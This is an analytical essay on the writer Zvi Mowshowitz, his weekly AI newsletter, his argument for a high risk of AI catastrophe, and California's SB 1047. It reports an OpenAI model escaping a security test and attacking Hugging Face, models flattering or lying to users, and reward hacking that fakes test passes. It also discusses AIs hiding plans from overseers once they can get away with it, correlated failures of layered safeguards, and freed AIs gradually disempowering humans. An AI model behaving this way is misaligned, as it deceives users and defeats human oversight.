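# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI roundups and his pessimistic case on AI risk

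## How a games player came to write a weekly AI review

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, carries a numbered weekly review of events in artificial intelligence. He began it in February 2023 and published issue 197 on 3 December 2026. He covers new products, court cases and stock prices, and he tells a lot of jokes, but he cares most about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. He thinks advanced AI is likely to end in such a catastrophe unless its course changes. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network around the web forum LessWrong whose members try to reason better, and many of whom worried about AI long before chatbots. He says he has worried about it since about 2007.

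He first made his name at Magic: The Gathering, a game in which each player builds a deck from collectible cards. He won Pro Tour Tokyo in 2001 and entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. In their Fortune profile *A kind of ‘Magic’*, Hackett and Roberts (2020) traced his style to his small allowance as a teenager, when he built decks from other players' cast-offs and needed unorthodox strategies to win with them. Companies later asked him to test unreleased games, and several times he found a flaw that guaranteed victory. He went on to play poker, work for the gambling industry in Las Vegas and bet on sports for a living. He also ran MetaMed, a medical research firm that closed in 2015, and traded at the quantitative firm Jane Street. Hackett and Roberts put Jane Street first, but Mowshowitz puts MetaMed first. He then traded cryptocurrency for about a year and worked on an unsuccessful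 digital card game. He later founded Balsa Research, a think tank that has argued for more housing, for reform of federal environmental review and for repeal of the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports.

His years of betting shaped how he thinks about attention. He told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie, in *Bet on it*, that a bettor's great advantage is being able to do nothing. A bettor can look at a hundred markets in a day, pass on ninety-seven, and bet on the three where the bookmaker has made a mistake.

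### The COVID-19 updates

Mowshowitz thinks he started writing about COVID-19 in February 2020. The posts became weekly, and he learned that hundreds of people relied on them so they could stop following the pandemic themselves.

*Covid 1/6/22* (2022), the issue of 6 January, is typical. It opens with a three-line summary, followed by a comparison of his last forecasts with the results. The week before, he had forecast 3.5 million American cases and 10,800 deaths; the results were 3.57 million and 8,814. He called the case forecast a "random bullseye" and the death forecast "a big miss", which he took as a sign that the Omicron variant had displaced its predecessor faster than he had thought. His new forecast was 6 million cases and 9,700 deaths. The rest of the issue is arranged by topic, including vaccines, drugs, schools and censorship, and quotes what other people had said that week,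 with his verdict after each quotation.

One of those verdicts, on Twitter's permanent suspension of a user after five rule violations, shows how he works. Mowshowitz tried to find all five, reported that he could not locate the second, and quoted the Washington Post on the last, a claim about vaccine deaths based on a federal database of reported side effects. He presumed the claim was false, but the reason the newspaper reported, that the database may be incomplete or inaccurate, did not show that it was. He objected that rules written this way fail to separate a dangerous falsehood from a true statement made in good faith.

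Much of the value of Mowshowitz's Covid posts was their speed. When a more infectious variant appeared in England in December 2020, the blogger Jacob Falkovich told his readers in *Seeing the New Covid Variant Smoke* (2020) that most of his information came from Mowshowitz's post and the links and comments attached to it. Writing quickly also led to mistakes. Mowshowitz had warned in that post of a possible large wave between March and May 2021, but the wave did not come, and he later added a note at the top saying so.

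Big stories were hard to fit into the weekly format. In December 2021, Mowshowitz wrote in *Covid 12/9* that he had decided, based on data about what people used and shared, to rely less on the weekly post and write about particular issues as they arose. By then he had published five separate posts on Omicron. He divides his AI writing the same way, between weekly posts and separate posts on individual topics.

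### From COVID-19 to AI

Mowshowitz ended his weekly COVID posts with *Covid 2/23/23* (2023), where he told readers that he now had to see about the possibility of AI destroying all value in the universe, and that this was not his "desired first pick". As COVID-19 wound down, he had joked that weekly AI posts should replace the COVID ones, and his readers told him to go ahead.

Mowshowitz wrote the first issue, *AI #1*, in response to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine, which was threatening some users and declaring love to a New York Times reporter. He had a browser window full of tabs about it. He took his opening examples from a compilation on LessWrong, cut them down, added others from the press and Twitter, and commented as he went, often to say that the behavior was less remarkable than it seemed. When the reporter asked Sydney to describe its hidden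 "shadow self" and got a list of destructive wishes, Mowshowitz thought the model had simply answered the question well, since a system that predicts text will produce dark text if someone asks for it. He deferred on the technical cause to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom he quoted at length. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had rushed out an early GPT-4 model without the training from human feedback that had made ChatGPT tamer.

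He also called himself an amateur "the same way I am one everywhere else" and left out most technical work and most material more than a week old. He warned that he could seldom get experts' comments before publishing because of what he calls the speed premium, the extra value of publishing early. According to a notice on the LessWrong copy of *AI #1*, he was still editing the text in response to late feedback.

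Mowshowitz carried over the collecting, the long quotations, the verdicts and the habit of correcting after publication from his COVID posts. He dropped the weekly forecast and its result, at least as a standing feature; neither *AI #1* nor the contents list of a recent issue has anything like it. Part of the reason must be that a COVID forecast could be checked against case counts after a week, while few questions about AI risk can be checked against a regularly published number. Still, without the forecasts, readers lack the most visible check on his judgment that his COVID readers had.

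His trading background still shows in how he handles claims. In *AI #11* he relayed a report that someone could earn a 500 percent return by having a language model read headlines and trading on them first. He said he did not believe it, and that even if he did, the profit would not last long because others could copy the strategy.

### One issue taken apart

*AI #196* (2026), dated 26 November, has an introduction and 31 sections. The sections fall into rough groups.

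| Sections | Typical headings | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Language Models Offer Mundane Utility; On Your Marks; Choose Your Fighter | What current systems are good for, how they score on tests, which one to use |
| 7–9 | Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon; The Hackening; They Took Our Jobs | Present harms: fakes, security incidents, effects on employment |
| 10–12 | Get Involved; In Other AI News; Show Me the Money | Openings for readers, short news, business |
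| 13–16 | Quiet Speculations; Quickly, There's No Time; Pacing the Frontier | Forecasts, the speed of progress, proposals to control it |
| 17–19 | The Quest for Sane Regulations; The Ballad of Jensen Huang; But China | Laws, politics and China |
| 20–25 | The Week in Audio; People Just Say Things; Rhetorical Innovation | Interviews and public argument, plus some smaller disputes |
| 26–28 | Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence Is Difficult; Cooperative Alignment | Research on how AI systems behave, and how people should treat them |
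| 29–30 | People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone; Other People Are Not as Worried | Who has voiced alarm lately, and who has not |
| 31 | The Lighter Side | Jokes |

"Mundane utility" is his name for ordinary practical usefulness. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. He explains on the about page of Don't Worry About the Vase that he deliberately starts with usefulness, then covers everyday harms and new developments, and hopes readers will stay for the material on catastrophe, though he encourages them to read whatever they find most valuable.

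Bold type in the table of contents marks what he considers unusually important that week. *AI #196* has six bold headings, not all about danger. One is about which model to use (Google's Gemini Neon had impressed people), and another is a request for Anthropic to stop retiring old versions of its model Claude.

Some headings change with the news. Twelve of the first nineteen in the following issue, *AI #197* (2026), also appear in *AI #196*. The new ones include one on copyright and one called "The Plan Is No Plan."

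Mowshowitz covers the week's largest stories in separate posts. Before *AI #196*, he had already written at length about two: Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and President Trump had intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The introduction gives each a sentence or two and a link, though Huang's return also has a section further down, under a bold heading. The introduction also lists posts still to come. He had written about the system card of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that reports the model's safety tests and known faults, but not yet about what the model could do. He also promised to cover, within the week, a debate over "handoverism", which is about whether building superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task) would mean handing it lasting power over humanity's future.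 A week later he had published the post on the model's abilities and postponed the one on handoverism to the next day.

Mowshowitz says he usually publishes five posts a week. His archive page, as it stood on 24 April 2026, lists twelve in the sixteen days from 9 April, which is very close to that rate. Half of them covered just two frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), with three posts on Anthropic's Claude Mythos and then three on Claude Opus 4.7, which he began covering less than a week after he finished with Mythos. Only two were weekly roundups, and one of those came out a day late because he had stopped to critique a podcast interview with Huang. After a vacation in November, he returned to what he called in *AI #197* a "full seven-day schedule" and was still behind.

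### His rules, and what they cost

Mowshowitz now considers himself a journalist, though his rules are kinder to sources than most journalists'. He honours requests for confidentiality even when a source makes them after speaking, which newspapers ordinarily refuse to do, but he will not withdraw what he has already published. He also tries not to reveal confidential information through what he leaves out. People can ask him not to mention them in the newsletter, and he will try to comply unless they are too involved in events.

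He is looser with quotations. He fixes typos, moves paragraph breaks, condenses, and turns prose into numbered lists, typically without marking the change. He uses an ellipsis where he has cut for space and square brackets for a paraphrase. He tells readers to check the original where it matters. This is sensible, because a quotation in the roundup is good evidence of what someone argued but weaker evidence of their exact words.

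Mowshowitz writes that he "cannot do full fact checking on everything" because of the need for speed, the cost of verification, and his decision to keep everything free. He tries to signal how much he trusts each source and leaves out what looks too doubtful. When someone points out a mistake, he corrects the web version. Subscribers who read only the email may never see the correction, though he may repeat an important one in a later post. He also says he isn't sure whether he makes too many errors or too few. Like a trader, he would take an error rate of zero as a sign that he was publishing too slowly.

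Paid subscribers get no extra content. He also sells consulting time at $1,000 an hour, or half that for non-commercial projects he considers clearly beneficial. He says he has signed no agreement whose existence he can't reveal, but the about page doesn't list his clients.

### Complaints from readers

Regular readers have complained of repetition. In the LessWrong comments on *Covid 1/6/22*, one wrote that some of the recurring criticism, such as that of excessive restrictions, added little from post to post, and admitted to skimming. Another replied that few people read every issue, so newcomers needed to see the worst examples at least once. In *On Writing #2*, Mowshowitz defends length by arguing that a writer should either cut as much as possible or put everything in, and avoid the middle. He told McKenzie that he expects people to pick and choose from his "metric ton of words". That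 suits a reader who wants news on one topic better than one who wants to test his overall argument, which is scattered over hundreds of posts.

Tone is harder to separate from the wider quarrel about AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic of existential risk, complained on Twitter that believers in that risk had publicly called him stupid more often than anyone else had. He meant the whole camp and did not single out Mowshowitz. Still, *AI #1* had a section for "bad" takes on AI safety, and the heading People Just Say Things sounds dismissive. Mowshowitz offers the people he criticises a correction if he has misstated their views.

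Mowshowitz's selection of material may be the more serious issue, because someone who reads the roundup in place of the news can't see what he left out. He also argues through his headings, which sort people into the worried and the "not as worried" and so treat worry as the standard. His views on risk are no secret, so this misleads nobody, but the roundup is still an advocate's digest.

### Who reads it

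The newsletter's about page gives no subscriber total. Reletter's directory page for *Don't Worry About the Vase* put paid subscribers in 2026 only in the "hundreds" and counted 1,146 issues over five years. Paying brings no benefits, so the number of paid subscribers is a poor guide to how many people read for free.

There is better evidence of who some of the readers are. McKenzie, who ran the vaccine-information project VaccinateCA, came to know Mowshowitz through the COVID posts. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, called the newsletter "indispensable" when he introduced the episode *Zvi's Mic Works!*, Mowshowitz's record twelfth appearance on the show. Vox published an essay by Mowshowitz on AI safety in December 2023. TechCrunch cited him in July 2026 when covering an OpenAI model that had broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts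 AI models.

The evidence that people with power over AI read Mowshowitz comes mostly from him. He told McKenzie that the newsletter lets him speak directly to people at major AI companies and in national security, but he named none. In *AI #196* he thanked those who listen to his advice in private and those who trust him to steer large sums to causes he believes in.

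## The case for high risk, set out in 2023 and revised since

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Mowshowitz's early estimate is usually quoted as 60 percent, from an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee. In April 2025 he told Nathan Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, that his estimate had "gone up to 0.7". In September 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he leaned slightly higher, but not enough to say 0.8. He doesn't think anyone can justify a second digit of precision.

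By then he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do, to arrive somewhat later than he had thought. He considered that good news, but weighed it against the American government's willingness to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and growing evidence that current training makes models behave worse.

He didn't define doom in either conversation, but the ways of losing he listed in April go beyond extinction to include a coup, a "malignant god emperor" and a slow loss of human influence. He set no deadline, and he seems to have meant the overall risk, not just the risk if someone builds superintelligence, because one of his reasons for hope was that building it might take a while. This makes 0.7 a stronger claim than the same number from someone who takes superintelligence as given. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median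 of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known pessimist, says more than 95 percent.

Mowshowitz's own arguments would put his estimate above 0.7. He lowers it because his model could be wrong and because other people remain more optimistic, much as a bettor moves toward the market price when he can't explain why it differs from his own.

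In *AI #196*, in November 2026, Mowshowitz gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". This doesn't retract his case for high risk, since a 70 percent risk still leaves a 30 percent chance of survival, and two weeks earlier he had written of a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027.

### From better models to lost control

His argument starts with why companies keep building more capable systems. Customers want reliability, but they want capability more. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users so heavily that he considered it badly misaligned, and a loud group still demands it back. OpenAI's o3 often lied, and people used it anyway because it reasoned better than anything else. He used both examples in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, in August 2026, to argue that the market won't make companies fix alignment.

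AI also speeds up the development of more AI. In April 2025 he thought the leading companies were already in a mild form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. In March 2026 he said on The Cognitive Revolution that humans had "stopped writing the code" but were still in charge of the process, and he called this the start of the middle game. He fears that each model will train the next, with the cycle shrinking from a month to a week.

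Mowshowitz thinks alignment is going wrong in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting a result. A model rewarded for passing a software test may write code that simply reports a pass. People usually notice this now, but a model that understands its overseers well enough will cheat only when it expects to get away with it, so visible cheating could stop just as the problem becomes serious. He expects the ability to hide plans, disguise reasoning and manipulate people to appear at roughly the same time.

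This is why he rejects "defense in depth", the hope that many imperfect safeguards will together be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has suggested that humanity might muddle through this way. Mowshowitz answered with a trader's maxim, that "all correlations in a crisis go to 1". If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in ten thousand gets past all four, but if whatever defeats one defeats them all, one in ten does. He grants that the layers gain time but objects to relying on them once the system they guard is better at finding holes than the people who built the safeguards.

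Mowshowitz also argues that if each model only tries to preserve the values of the last, errors will build up, as in a copy of a copy. He hopes instead for a model that wants to become better and wants its successor to be better still, although he doubts that it is wise to leave alignment research to AI.

Mowshowitz would still be worried if all this succeeded and every AI did what its owner asked. Owners who gave their AIs more freedom would get better results than those who insisted on approving each step, so competition would favor them. Some people would also free their AIs on purpose; he guesses that about a tenth of people in tech want AI to take over. The AIs with the most freedom would then gather more computing power and other resources until humans couldn't get what they need to live, even if no AI rebelled. He compares this to ancient Rome, where owners let some slaves earn their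 freedom because it was profitable.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that AI could remove that need. Mowshowitz applies this to the rich as well. Someone who hopes to live off shares after human labor loses its value is relying on "marks in the database", which he doesn't expect those with real power to respect for long.

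Mowshowitz dislikes both of the obvious responses to this competition. A single authority could limit what AIs decide and wouldn't have to match a more ruthless rival, but a small group would then hold enormous power. Spreading the power out avoids that but leaves nobody able to stop the competition. He thinks people tend to rule out the danger they understand best and forget the other. He has no solution and hopes AI will help people find one before it is too late.

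The evidence is stronger for some parts of the case than for others. Researchers have observed models cheating on tests, but the claim that obedient AIs would still push humans aside rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons. It also assumes that people will keep handing over control even when they can see the consequences.

### Moving the estimate

Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* (2023) collects the questions that underlie disagreements about AI risk. Two questions of this kind show how people can share most of his premises and still reach very different conclusions. The numbers here are illustrative and are not his.

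Suppose someone builds superintelligence, alignment has a 50 percent chance of working, and humans who have solved alignment have a 50 percent chance of keeping control afterwards. Both have to go well, so the risk is 75 percent. Raising the chance that alignment works to 95 percent lowers the risk only to 52.5 percent. If the chance of keeping control also rises to 90 percent, the risk falls to 14.5 percent.

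Optimists tend to leave out the second question. In August 2026 Mowshowitz said that a 95 percent chance of alignment means a P(doom) of at least 5 percent, not exactly 5 percent. He had already complained in July 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, that people treat alignment as a "weird Boolean", something a system either has or lacks.

The chance that superintelligence arrives at all matters just as much. Someone who puts it at 60 percent this century, and sees no comparable danger without superintelligence, would lower the 75 percent to 45 percent. An estimate like his therefore requires pessimism, or at least doubt, on several questions at once, but no single extreme assumption.

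Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are more certain. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its conclusion. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Mowshowitz accepts most of their argument but disagrees with a comparison MIRI likes, in which aligning a superintelligence is like aiming a rocket at the moon, and anyone who doesn't know how to aim will certainly miss. He replies that a rocket might land if it could correct its own course and wanted to. He says readers should be very skeptical of his technical ideas because he is not a machine learning expert.

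### The dial of progress

Mowshowitz is otherwise enthusiastic about new technology. He wants more housing, more energy and fewer permits, and he likes using AI. In 2023 he tried to explain why people who agreed with him about all of that, such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, dismissed extinction risk with arguments he considered strangely weak.

In EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), Mowshowitz discussed with Russ Roberts his theory that supporters of progress who avoid warning about AI see public debate as a fight over a single dial. Society builds more of everything when the dial is turned up and needs permission for everything when it is turned down. On this view, if the public can't handle a narrower message, any warning about AI also turns the dial down for housing and medicine, so a supporter of progress shouldn't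 give one. Mowshowitz saw the same thing in the pandemic, when people argued for more restrictions or fewer and seldom asked what each one did.

He thought the theory was partly true, and said that if he controlled such a dial he would turn it up nearly as far as it went, even with AI included, because a richer and calmer society would make better decisions about AI. But he would much rather have separate dials for AI and everything else, because people can survive and fix their mistakes with most technologies but might not with superintelligence. So he proposed a bargain in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for progress elsewhere, and advocates of progress would stop making bad arguments against worrying about AI.

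In August 2026 he gave a more concrete reason to make the exception. Suppose someone had told you in 2020 that you could only ever use models three months behind the frontier, in return for a much lower risk of catastrophe. You would get the same future three months late. Only people who think progress is so explosive that three months makes an enormous difference would have much to lose, and they have accepted the main premise of the case for caution.

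The dial is less satisfying as an account of his opponents. It explains why someone might argue badly for a good cause, but it can't show that their arguments are bad. Cowen's argument in particular needs a separate answer.

### If nobody can predict the outcome

Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as important as AI. People who saw the first printing presses could not have predicted how printing would change religion and politics. In his view, a detailed story that ends in extinction is one of countless possible stories, and refusing to build AI also has unpredictable consequences. He also asked why people who were so worried had not produced a formal model that other researchers could criticize, as climate scientists had.

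Mowshowitz's best answer is a comparison with chess. He can't predict which moves Magnus Carlsen would play against him, but he can predict who would win, even if Carlsen started two pawns down. It is sometimes possible to predict a result without knowing how it will come about. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face is a good example. Mowshowitz had long expected a model to break out of its confinement some day, but not that the confinement would have internet access or that nobody would check on it for a week.

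The comparison assumes that humans and AI will be playing against each other, though, which Cowen doubts. Mowshowitz needs his arguments about training and competition to show that AI, unlike a printing press, will have a side or act as if it did. He also hasn't provided the model requested of him. His list of cruxes separates the questions but doesn't show how to combine the answers, and nobody can rebuild his 0.7 from it. But if the future is as unpredictable as Cowen claims, he can't be confident that going ahead is safe either.

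### If alignment is easy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, both AI researchers, argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers can inspect every number inside the network, and training adjusts those numbers directly toward the behavior they want. Parents can do nothing like that to a brain, yet most children grow up to be decent. Belrose and Pope also argued that human values appear throughout the training text, so a model should learn them early, before it is capable enough to scheme.

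Mowshowitz concedes part of this. He thinks developers have been lucky, and that today's models are reasonably friendly considering how little effort has gone into making them so. But he objects to what comes after. In April 2025 he complained that humanity seemed "determined to lose even the highly winnable game boards", citing OpenAI's decision to release o3 despite clear signs that it deceived users.

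David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who runs a British government-funded programme on AI safety, has made a newer version of the optimistic case. His P(doom) has fallen from around 70 percent to under 5. He thinks that training a model on a written constitution of good conduct makes it good, that heavy reinforcement learning makes it bad, and that customers will push companies toward the constitutional method. Mowshowitz also puts much of his hope in that method, but he notes that Claude, which Anthropic trains that way, has behaved badly. He uses the phrase "people don't just" to dismiss plans that depend on every company adopting the better technique. Finally, he repeats his argument that even obedient AIs could push humans aside.

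The behavior of models since 2023 is evidence against the strong form of Belrose and Pope's argument. Developers have direct access to a network's numbers, but this has not let them train away deception. Mowshowitz said the important failure in the Hugging Face attack was that the model tried it at all. He thinks the model would have correctly answered no if asked whether the attack served its user, but that it never checked. That looks more like carelessness than a hidden plan against humanity. He has good reason to say that alignment takes more than the "moderate prudence" that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has said would probably be enough, but it is still unclear whether alignment is as hard as he fears.

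### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Developers have to turn a new capability into a product, and organizations then have to change how they work to use it, which is slow, especially where errors have serious consequences. They argue that intelligence is different from power, because a clever system can do only what people allow it to do, and companies have strong reasons to keep control of systems that could ruin them. They also doubt that AI can do much better than skilled humans at predicting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because those tasks have limits that more intelligence won't remove.

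Mowshowitz disagrees most sharply about persuasion. He thinks one good adviser whom Kamala Harris trusted could have won her the close 2024 election, and that persuading a president to avoid a tariff war could be worth about 3 percent of American output. In his view, a superintelligence could run many such efforts at once and could also cheat. In September 2025, when White House officials were calling AI an ordinary technology, he objected that this position makes sense only if one assumes AGI isn't coming.

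Mowshowitz accepts that when earlier machines destroyed jobs, people found new ones. He expects this time to differ because AI will be able to do the new jobs too, and will learn them faster than people can retrain. In March 2026 he guessed that AI was adding between half a percentage point and one point to annual American growth. Cowen had predicted about half a point, so his guess is not evidence of a sudden break with the past.

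Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about offices so far. Their argument is weaker for AI companies, which adopt their own tools immediately, without waiting for the rest of the economy. If those companies can automate most of their research, the systems that reach everyone else may be far more capable than the ones people were slowly learning to use. Mowshowitz's timelines now depend largely on that possibility.

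### Timelines and track record

In September 2025 Mowshowitz said the chance of AGI arriving that year had fallen at least tenfold in four months. He had also cut his estimates for 2026 and 2027 but hardly changed the one for 2030. The main reason to expect AGI very soon had been the possibility of a big surprise, and none had occurred. He also correctly predicted that OpenAI would not release a major advance called GPT-6 before the end of 2025.

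He was less convincing on mathematics. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Labenz thought this showed that their reasoning carried over to problems without easily checked answers. Mowshowitz, who had once trained alongside future Olympiad competitors, played down the result. He pointed out that the third problem that year had been unusually easy, every system had failed the sixth, and contest problems need only a small set of tools. These points were correct, but fourteen months later Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Labenz's reading now looks better.

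His writing about jobs had the opposite fault. In 2023, when some people were reportedly using chatbots to hold several full-time jobs, he wrote a post about AI's effect on office work. In mid-2026, AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* judged that he had perhaps been "a little early", and that office automation was going distinctly slower than expected while AI advanced rapidly in mathematics and programming.

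By November 2026 Mowshowitz's timelines had shortened again. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, had reported that AI was speeding up AI research, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now treated an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline. In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed there was a real chance of superintelligence within a year, but thought there had been "too much updating". He told readers to prepare both for a crazy 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. A week later, in *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

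Mowshowitz expects that if 2027 passes quietly, critics will say the people who warned about it have been discredited. He thinks they should lose only a little credibility, as the statistician Nate Silver would have deserved to if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99 percent sure of Clinton. The comparison is fair, but Mowshowitz described the risk for 2027 as "real and substantial", which can't be scored the way Silver's published number can.

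He does give numbers for some smaller questions. In August 2026 he put the chance of a serious biological incident in the next twelve months at roughly 5 percent. A single forecast like that is little evidence of his accuracy, whatever the outcome, and a fair test would need dozens. He has sometimes started on this. In *AI #45* he described experimenting with prediction markets on many questions about 2024, and planned to grade his predictions for 2023. Most of those were not about AI.

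## SB 1047, later AI laws and advice on donations, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "generally against California trying to act like it is the federal government", though he understood why Wiener didn't want to wait for Congress. The bill got little attention until a wave of objections spread across Twitter and Substack. Mowshowitz answered them in long posts and in an article for the magazine Asterisk, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had started out sceptical, relayed Mowshowitz's findings that it was a pretty good bill and that people had been misrepresenting it.

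### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further on new data, became responsible for the result if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but only a new law could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

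Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to judge whether the company had followed it. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model.

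Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

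Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the developers' duties. Fines applied if a violation had hurt someone, led to property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, so a company that spent $100 million on that computing risked a fine of $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a company to change course before any harm occurred. Employees who reported problems had separate protection, and victims could still sue for negligence.

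### What Mowshowitz liked and what he thought the amendments cost

In *Guide to SB 1047* (August 2024), Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause and called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He valued it mainly for transparency. He wrote that if someone in national security asked him what the country needed most, he would say it needed to know what was happening inside the AI companies.

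Mowshowitz told his readers that SB 1047 would require developers to publish their safety test results and an assessment of the remaining risk. The final text would have required them to publish only redacted copies of their safety protocol and audit report. They would have had to send the risk assessment to the Attorney General and keep their test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

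The legislature had just amended the bill, largely as Anthropic had suggested. Mowshowitz thought some changes were clear improvements, such as dropping a rule that would have made sellers of computing power charge uniform prices. He saw drawbacks in others. The legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and he worried that a court might accept reckless behavior as reasonable if the whole industry behaved that way. He found it "rather scary" that large fines would come only after harm or in an emergency, when it might be too late for anyone to collect them.

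The amendments also dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, which would have given the state its own experts. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House and then joined OpenAI, had warned that a new regulator would go looking for things to regulate. Mowshowitz thought this was a fair worry about regulators in general, but that the government badly needed the expertise. He would have preferred a stronger bill, and a federal one if Congress could pass it. He still supported SB 1047 because the amendments had reduced its drawbacks even more than its benefits.

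Mowshowitz had complained earlier that the first version of the bill didn't clearly separate a new model from a modified copy of an old one. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, credited him with discussing this flaw. His complaint led to a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which settled most of the problem.

### Would it have hurt start-ups and open models?

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, called the bill an attack on open source and AI innovation. Other opponents predicted that start-ups would leave California.

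The bill's text gives little support to the claim about start-ups. Hardly any start-up spends $100 million on the computing for one model, and Mowshowitz offered to bet against anyone who expected an exodus from California. For the few companies the bill did cover, he cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit costing less than $500,000, or half a percent of the cost of the cheapest model covered. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, because many build on models that larger companies give away. If the bill had stopped Meta from releasing one, start-ups would have had to do without it wherever they were based, so moving to Texas wouldn't have helped.

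SB 1047's shutdown rule covered only copies of a model "controlled by a developer". Some opponents wrongly claimed that it would ban open models, since nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. Mowshowitz considered the limit a special favor to open models, and possibly a dangerous one.

Opponents also feared that a developer would have to pay for any harm someone else did with a modified copy of its model. Mowshowitz replied that the developer would be liable only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. He read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. But the bill's final definition of a derivative is badly drafted. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheaper modifications that people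 were arguing about. Developers still had to plan for such modifications in their protocols, but a court would have had to decide who was liable for them.

A real disagreement about risk remained. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back or stop users from removing its safeguards. For a dangerous enough model, reasonable care might therefore mean never releasing the weights. Mowshowitz accepted this and thought it was right. People who expected open models to stay fairly harmless, or who didn't trust a court to recognize reasonable care, had grounds to object even if they had read the whole bill.

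Mowshowitz named three good reasons to oppose the bill: disbelief in catastrophic harm, opposition to regulation on principle, and a belief, which few people would endorse, that companies should be free to deploy AI even when they are negligent about catastrophe. He added that he could be wrong about the costs and benefits, and that someone might put the costs higher and the benefits lower than he did. That is closer to what his more serious opponents thought.

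### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

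Mowshowitz thought this explanation made little sense, because opponents had spent months saying the bill would crush small developers and Newsom was now faulting it for leaving them out. Mowshowitz had already addressed both of Newsom's points in the guide. He argued there that the cost of training was the best available sign of which models might be dangerous, and that the bill then required companies to test what those models could do. He also expected rules about particular uses, like those in the European Union's AI Act, to slow AI down more while doing less to prevent a catastrophe.

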